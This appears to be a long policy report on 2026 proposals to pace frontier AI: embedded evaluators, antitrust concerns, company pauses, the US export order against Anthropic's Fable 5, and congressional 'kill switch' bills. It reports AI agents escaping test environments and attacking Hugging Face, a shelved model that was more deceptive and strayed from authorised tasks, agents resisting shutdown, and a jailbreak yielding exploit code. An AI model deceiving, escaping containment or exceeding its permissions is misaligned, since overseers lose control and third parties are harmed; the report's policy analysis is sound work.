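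He also explained what researchers would do with the extra time, a question he thought supporters of the 2023 letter could not answer. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so slowing down to study such dangers then, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. He believed that an extra year or two of this work, before models reached critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

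His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

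Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Anthropic could redact passages only for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality, and the evaluators could say publicly when the redactions mattered. Anthropic already publishes reports hundreds of pages long, but Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

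Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. As Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the comparison fails on one point. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, but an evaluator such as the nonprofit METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. It can still tell the public and rival companies whether Anthropic is keeping a promise to slow down, which nobody outside a laboratory could do in 2023.

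For democracies, Amodei wanted regulation that covers every American frontier company, so that none loses business by being careful. He preferred checkpoints based on a model's capabilities to limits on training compute or on the use of AI in research, which he thought companies could get round more easily. For example, a model able to break out of an ordinary sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test software, would need certified alignment before release.

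The AI Futures Project disagrees, and in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) favours capping the compute that companies spend on AI research over relying on checkpoints. At a checkpoint, somebody must judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over that judgement. A cap requires only an honest account of how companies used their chips, though a company could disguise research as something else.

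Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He considered a full pause unlikely any time soon.

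He also accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months, well short of the extra year or two he hoped for. His plan therefore needs either China's cooperation or a longer lead. He wanted to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, but this may make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate.

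### What the other company heads endorsed

Musk wrote "Dario is right". His agreement was a surprise, because his company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared, according to Parekh.

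Altman went further than the others. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would admit them too, and welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. The same day, Fortune released an interview in which he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Forgoing a share sale that year was a much larger sacrifice for the company than praising an essay.

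None of the three named a rate of progress, a date or a model he would delay. Berkowitz questioned whether they agreed on what "slow" meant, and suggested that a voluntary slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators of both parties were hearing from frightened voters, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI. The endorsements are equally consistent with sincere alarm and political self-protection.

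President Trump held that AI needed no regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called him a fool for saying so, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick.

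This was a useful test, because a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would not slow down alone. But failing it would prove less than Sacks claimed, because a company that sincerely feared both AI and its competitors might also refuse to slow down first.

### How a joint slowdown could protect the leaders

Critics told NPR that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader and both make a month's progress each month. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's present level. By then the leader is still as far ahead, and it has had the better product to sell for all eight months.

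Safety rules also have fixed costs. If testing, audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. A slowdown could also weaken price competition and keep prices high for longer, because a new frontier model usually forces rivals to cut the prices of their older ones.

Anthropic had more to gain from this than most. Karpf notes that it was preparing to go public after two consecutive profitable quarters and had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei did not delay the sale, which Karpf takes as a sign that his concern had limits. The columnist Tiana Lowe Doescher argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026) that the company needed the industry to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless revenue kept accelerating. As with Musk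 in 2023, a commercial motive is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

### How waiting could help everyone else

If only the leader slows down, its lead shrinks instead. In the same example, a leader that halves its speed while the follower continues as before loses half a month of its lead every month, so the follower catches up after eight months. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

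The effect on competition therefore depends on which companies a rule covers. A limit on models that advance the frontier, like the pause requested in 2023, would let trailing companies catch up, but requiring a licence to train any large model would hold them back too.

Open-weight models make a cartel harder to maintain. If the leading companies raised prices or stopped improving their products, customers could download a rival model and run it themselves. In July 2026, 235 companies signed the letter Nvidia had promoted in defence of open-weight models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in these models because it sells chips to the people who run them, but the models still restrain the leaders' prices.

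A slowdown could remove this restraint if it came with limits on publishing or copying models. In his September essay, Amodei called for a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, to help keep China behind. Distillation is also one of the cheapest ways to catch up with Anthropic, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. A crackdown could therefore protect Anthropic's lead as well as America's.

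The risk of control by a few companies is greatest when a slowdown binds followers as tightly as leaders and also stops followers from copying the leaders. If the leading companies slow only themselves, their position should weaken, though less careful companies may take the lead.

### Why rivals may not simply agree

Under American antitrust law, it is risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output much like price-fixing. Each company may slow down on its own, but if they promise each other to do so, customers lose the competition that would have given them better products sooner.

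Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who disagreed should ask Congress to change the law. Courts could give the same answer to AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety.

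Amodei recognized the antitrust problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, with a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Both could be right about different activities. Companies can give evaluators access or share news of a security flaw without fixing anyone's output, but an agreed limit on the rate of progress is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

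The subscribers sued in federal court in California on 18 September (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. They claim that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the public replies to it, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

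The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed. Public statements can count as evidence of one, but an essay and a few approving posts that set no limits are weak evidence. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled the safety rules. On this view, the companies should slow down only when a government tells them to, which leaves no remedy while the government declines to do so.

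Some critics of the industry distrust the request for an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has better leadership. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust specialists' answers to a question about an exemption for AI companies. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

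Guidance has worked for a related problem. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies announced that companies could properly share information about cyber threats, because such information rarely reveals prices or business plans. The agencies could issue similar guidance on sharing information about dangerous behaviour in AI models. But guidance only explains how the agencies interpret the law. It would not stop subscribers from suing, as a formal exemption could, and it would be unlikely to cover an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

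### What the companies did

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if the dangers of its models outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which was the most important change in a company's promises before September. Later in the year, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI held some work back.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it did | What it did not stop |
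|---|---|---|---|
| July and September | OpenAI | Paused training after agents escaped from test environments, once for two weeks | Sales of existing models |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Work on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November |
| October | Anthropic | Gave six METR staff employee-like access | Any training or research |
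| November | OpenAI | Agreed terms with four outside assessors, including METR | Any training or research |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January | Research on better methods |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Promised not to use a new frontier model for research on stronger ones for 14 days after training it | Such research with older models |

OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, so they are poor evidence that the company is willing to slow down before something goes wrong. Its decision to shelve a model is better evidence. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up the release over problems that customers might never have noticed, although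 it had a replacement on sale within weeks.

The two companies give their evaluators different terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and redact confidential information. OpenAI still followed Anthropic's example within about two months, without any law or joint agreement.

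Anthropic's delay concerns pretraining, the long first stage of training. Amodei announced it in his second essay, saying Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (its trained parameters) and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and he was ready to extend it. He called six weeks "very substantial", given how closely American companies compete. Investors seemed untroubled. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and that the price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

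The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If each model helps to build the next, a wait between training a model and using it to develop its successor adds time to every cycle. Amodei presented the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step. He wants the law to require a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time each measure would buy:

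| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid acceleration | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
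| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

The six-week delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. When training starts, the company has better methods and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, and all the figures are very uncertain. They still suggest that a measure can hurt a company in a close race but do very little to postpone the danger.

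### Is a short wait worth anything?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the 14-day promise absurdly small. In his earlier reply to Amodei, he had imagined driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h when the only safe course was to stop. After the second essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

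Lifland acknowledges that even that total is generous, because it assumes that nothing else advances during the waits. His lower estimates account for research with older models. He still thinks the 14-day wait is worth having, partly because it lets the company practise a method it could later extend.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei will not adopt the 60-to-90-day wait until competitors have to do the same. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. This view aligns him with those who want companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against that idea in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended it in reply.

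The more a leading company's rivals rely on copying it, the more time it gains by stopping, as Gan calculated for rival countries. Even if rivals soon passed it, stopping could change minds, because a leading company that gave up billions of dollars in revenue would be hard to accuse of hype. Nobody knows how governments or rivals would react, and the shorter pauses so far have provided little evidence.

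In his second essay, Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The AI Futures Project disputes his confidence. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. It would have them resume only if China insists on racing, and then as slowly as they safely can. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead.

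### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the pause commitment Anthropic had dropped in February. The centre said more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

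Such a varied group can agree that Anthropic does not deserve its reputation without agreeing on what it should do instead. The statement also judges Anthropic by an absolute standard, so someone could sign it and still think Anthropic is the most careful of the frontier companies, or that none of them is safe.

Twelve days later, Amodei defended the company's strategy in his second essay. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He concedes many mistakes but thinks the company's record supports the strategy overall.

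The spread of embedded evaluators supports Amodei's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the pressure from recruits is real but objects that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, he argues, competing on both at once is a bad trade. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place. That weakens the case for leading, although a company far behind would have fewer recruits and customers through which to influence others.

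### A law to replace the promises

The second essay also outlines a federal law that would bind every frontier company. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The law would make embedded evaluators and a waiting period compulsory. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

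These powers would answer Karpf's complaint that nobody backs the evaluators. They would also move control from a few companies to a national government, because an agency could choose to lengthen the waiting period substantially. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with the power to block models but supports it, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own plans.

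Two parts of the outline count against the charge of regulatory capture. A company seeking rules to protect its position would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield compliant firms from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei rejecting both, arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that a company that follows the rules should still pay for harm it causes by carelessness. Compliance costs would still fall most heavily on small companies if the law defined a frontier company too broadly.

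## Government power over AI models in 2026

Amodei's proposed law would let the US government block a dangerous model. The government had already forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, without any AI law and without publishing its reasons. It then asked OpenAI to delay a model, and OpenAI did. Critics of a pause fear that power over AI will end up with a few governments, and these cases are the best evidence so far of how a government uses such power.

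### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and used smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to divert risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both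 models off for everyone.

Officials did not explain the danger in the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that they had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had given the same task to eight other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same code. If so, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable 5 did not protect anyone from this particular danger.

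David Sacks said the jailbreak was far more serious and could make a cyber weapon operable. He said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. The government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts.

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on its future models. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances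 changed. The government therefore gained lasting influence over Anthropic's releases, although no law requires the company to get them approved.

### A doubtful legal basis and a weak appeal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

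Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed Lutnick's letter. The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national. The rules also control the "release" of technology, which normally means handing over something like source code. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's weights. The government could argue that a rival might train a copy on enough of those answers. But the same rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

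The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the authority was at least plausible. He also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover such access.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Kessler said the decision was based on a risk evaluation, which he described as the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026). The same department therefore assessed the risks, chose the response and decided when to end it.

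A company can appeal a decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security under the bureau's *Part 756*, but the appeal goes to the bureau's own head. Going to court is also difficult. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual grounds for challenging a government agency, and the bureau's rules on judicial review let officials show a judge classified evidence without showing it to the company. Moloney (2025) found that companies on the bureau's trade blacklist face long delays and get only limited help from the courts. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic.

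Some critics suspected that a grudge lay behind the export order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, objected that the government had used a tool designed for foreign adversaries against a company that was already suing it. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, and the administration restricted one of Anthropic's rivals less than two weeks later. But the order was secret and gave no reasons, so even an honest official would have no way to disprove the charge.

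### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, and Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

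The government had issued no order that OpenAI could appeal. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company permission to proceed, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which invites companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and rules out compulsory licensing.

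Ten days after that order, however, Lutnick had required a licence from Anthropic. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen Lutnick impose a licence requirement on a competitor.

This supports the critics' fear that governments will extend their control over AI step by step, but not their claim that a pause leads to such control, since Lutnick needed only a 2018 export law. His order and the request to OpenAI also restricted only who could use finished models, and did not stop the companies from training stronger ones.

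### Did the campaigns contribute?

There is no sign that pause campaigns influenced the June restrictions. Officials justified the restrictions by citing the danger that foreigners would use the models for hacking or military intelligence, and Sacks attributed the order to the jailbreak. The AI company staff published their petition only after both companies' models were available again. Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have the power to block models, but he wanted independent testing and safeguards against political favouritism first.

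The campaigns may have had more influence on Congress, though security incidents probably mattered at least as much. Members introduced two of the bills described below on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and five days before the petition. In September, the day after Amodei's essay on pacing, Senator Adam Schiff opened *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) with the warnings of AI experts and executives. In November Representative Don Beyer cited both "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts" in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

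### The powers Congress is considering

Amodei modelled his June plan on aviation safety. An outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or withdraw it from sale.

The draft bill that Anthropic showed to legislators that autumn was much narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The jailbreak that Anthropic described in June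 would have fallen far short of this standard. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it even harder to block a dangerous model.

The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, an idea Amodei rejected six weeks later in his second essay on pacing. That makes the charge of regulatory capture harder to dismiss.

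The first bills in Congress appeared on 23 July. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The government could order a shutdown, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, began with independent audits and transparency reports. It came from a longer draft that would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called that draft the best federal framework yet but harmful overall because of the ban.

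By early December, according to the newsletter Transformer, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

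| Proposal | What the government could stop | Grounds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use of a model | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 serious casualties | Shown to legislators |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems already running | Risk of catastrophic harm | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous models | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Awaiting a vote |
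| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model without approval | Evaluation before release | Awaiting a vote |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models; growth in capabilities above a set rate | For an emergency stop, serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with listed "precursor" traits, and advanced AI development during a pause | The law itself, not a finding about one model | Introduced in September |

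None of these proposals is law. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, will be a priority in the next Congress.

The MONITOR Act would probably give a regulator more everyday power than the other two main proposals. An agency that must approve a model before release can hold it back by delaying the decision, while delay by an agency that must show a model is dangerous lets the model through. An approval system is safer when the regulator is short of staff, but it also makes delaying a company for political reasons easier.

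The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the staff petition asked for, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

Sanders and Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and decide in advance which kinds of AI are too dangerous to build. Deciding in advance leaves officials less room for favouritism but makes the definitions very important. The magazine Reason argued in November that the list of precursor traits would make today's AI illegal. If so, the department would regulate a large existing industry from its first day and could end up deciding which parts to spare.

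Jacobs and her colleagues promise companies "due process" under the SAFE AI Act. Unless Congress provides otherwise, a company could also challenge orders under any of these bills through the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts overturn arbitrary decisions. Either would give a company more protection than Anthropic had in June.

### State laws that require disclosure

State laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety plans and incident reports, took effect in January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. None of the three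 laws lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

Publishing a safety plan puts some pressure on a company, because California can fine it under SB 53 for breaking the plan. But the company can change the plan if it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent this.

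The fines are also small. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for the same company.

### The European Commission's power to restrict models

Besides imposing fines, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission cannot stop a company from training a model in California, but few companies would willingly lose all their European customers.

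The Commission has not yet used this power against a frontier model. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could withdraw a finished product but could do little about experiments that went wrong before release, as these tests did.

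### Ordering, contesting and lifting a stop

The law professor Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal problem sound like an engineering one. A law on stopping AI has to settle what can technically be stopped, who may order a stop, what evidence is enough, and whose expertise counts. In June Anthropic could easily cut off access to its models, but nobody had settled the other three points in advance.

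Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other documents on AI governance and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, for example, require a way to halt them and require users to suspend them if they seem dangerous, but do not specify who may order a suspension.

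He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Somebody usually had the means to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring but lacked clear authority, while the technical means were usually missing in cases involving vehicles and robots. The figures are approximate because the models relied on reports of varying quality and people are more likely to report harms that nobody stopped.

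Aviation has a much more settled procedure. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in a published order that gave its reasons. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned the flight control software and the public commented on the changes. The fixes required of Boeing were public. Anthropic also regained access by fixing a fault, but it negotiated the terms privately, and they went well beyond the fault.

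Courts can make a government justify a pause without preventing it from imposing one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the ban within a month because the evidence did not justify stopping every rig. The department issued a new ban with fuller reasons and lifted it that October. A court reviewing an AI pause might similarly ask why evidence about one model justifies stopping them all.

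AI agents are harder to stop than aircraft because they can run in many places at once and resist being stopped. In July, Hugging Face halted the attack on its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, a government official with the power to shut off OpenAI's models would not have known to use it. Perez therefore wants the law to require ways to stop an agent at several points, including the cloud services it runs on, and to provide for containing the damage when a stop fails.

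### One agency or several

The strongest case for a single agency is that few people have the skills to test frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But it warns that the strength of a rule requiring tests before release depends on CAISI's capacity to do the testing. A single agency could also hold every company to the same standard, whereas in June one part of the Commerce Department imposed a licence on Anthropic and two White House offices made an informal request to OpenAI.

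The main argument against an AI regulator is that whoever controls the agency controls the industry. All three main proposals would put the regulator in the department that sent the secret letter in June, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that all software has flaws, so an official looking for a reason to shut down a model could always find one.

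Private assessors would spread the power more widely. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI policy group, said a competitive market of verifiers would cope with new technology better than fixed rules. Deciding who should pay them is difficult. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator known for strictness might still lose customers.

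Dividing the work within government would keep most of the advantages of a single agency. CAISI could test models and publish the results, a separate official could order a stop, and a judge could review the order quickly. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also wants remedies proportionate to the problem. Lutnick might, for instance, have given Anthropic a week to block Amazon's technique before cutting off anyone's access. In a real emergency, the order would have to take effect before a judge reviewed it, but it could lapse after 14 days unless the judge extended it. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to defend his letter in court by 26 June.

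American courts would do less to help people in other countries, who lost access to both models because of a decision by a government they do not elect. Some European lawmakers responded in June by calling for the EU to develop AI that the US government could not switch off. If other governments reach the same conclusion, more countries will train frontier models, and any future pause will need the consent of all of them.
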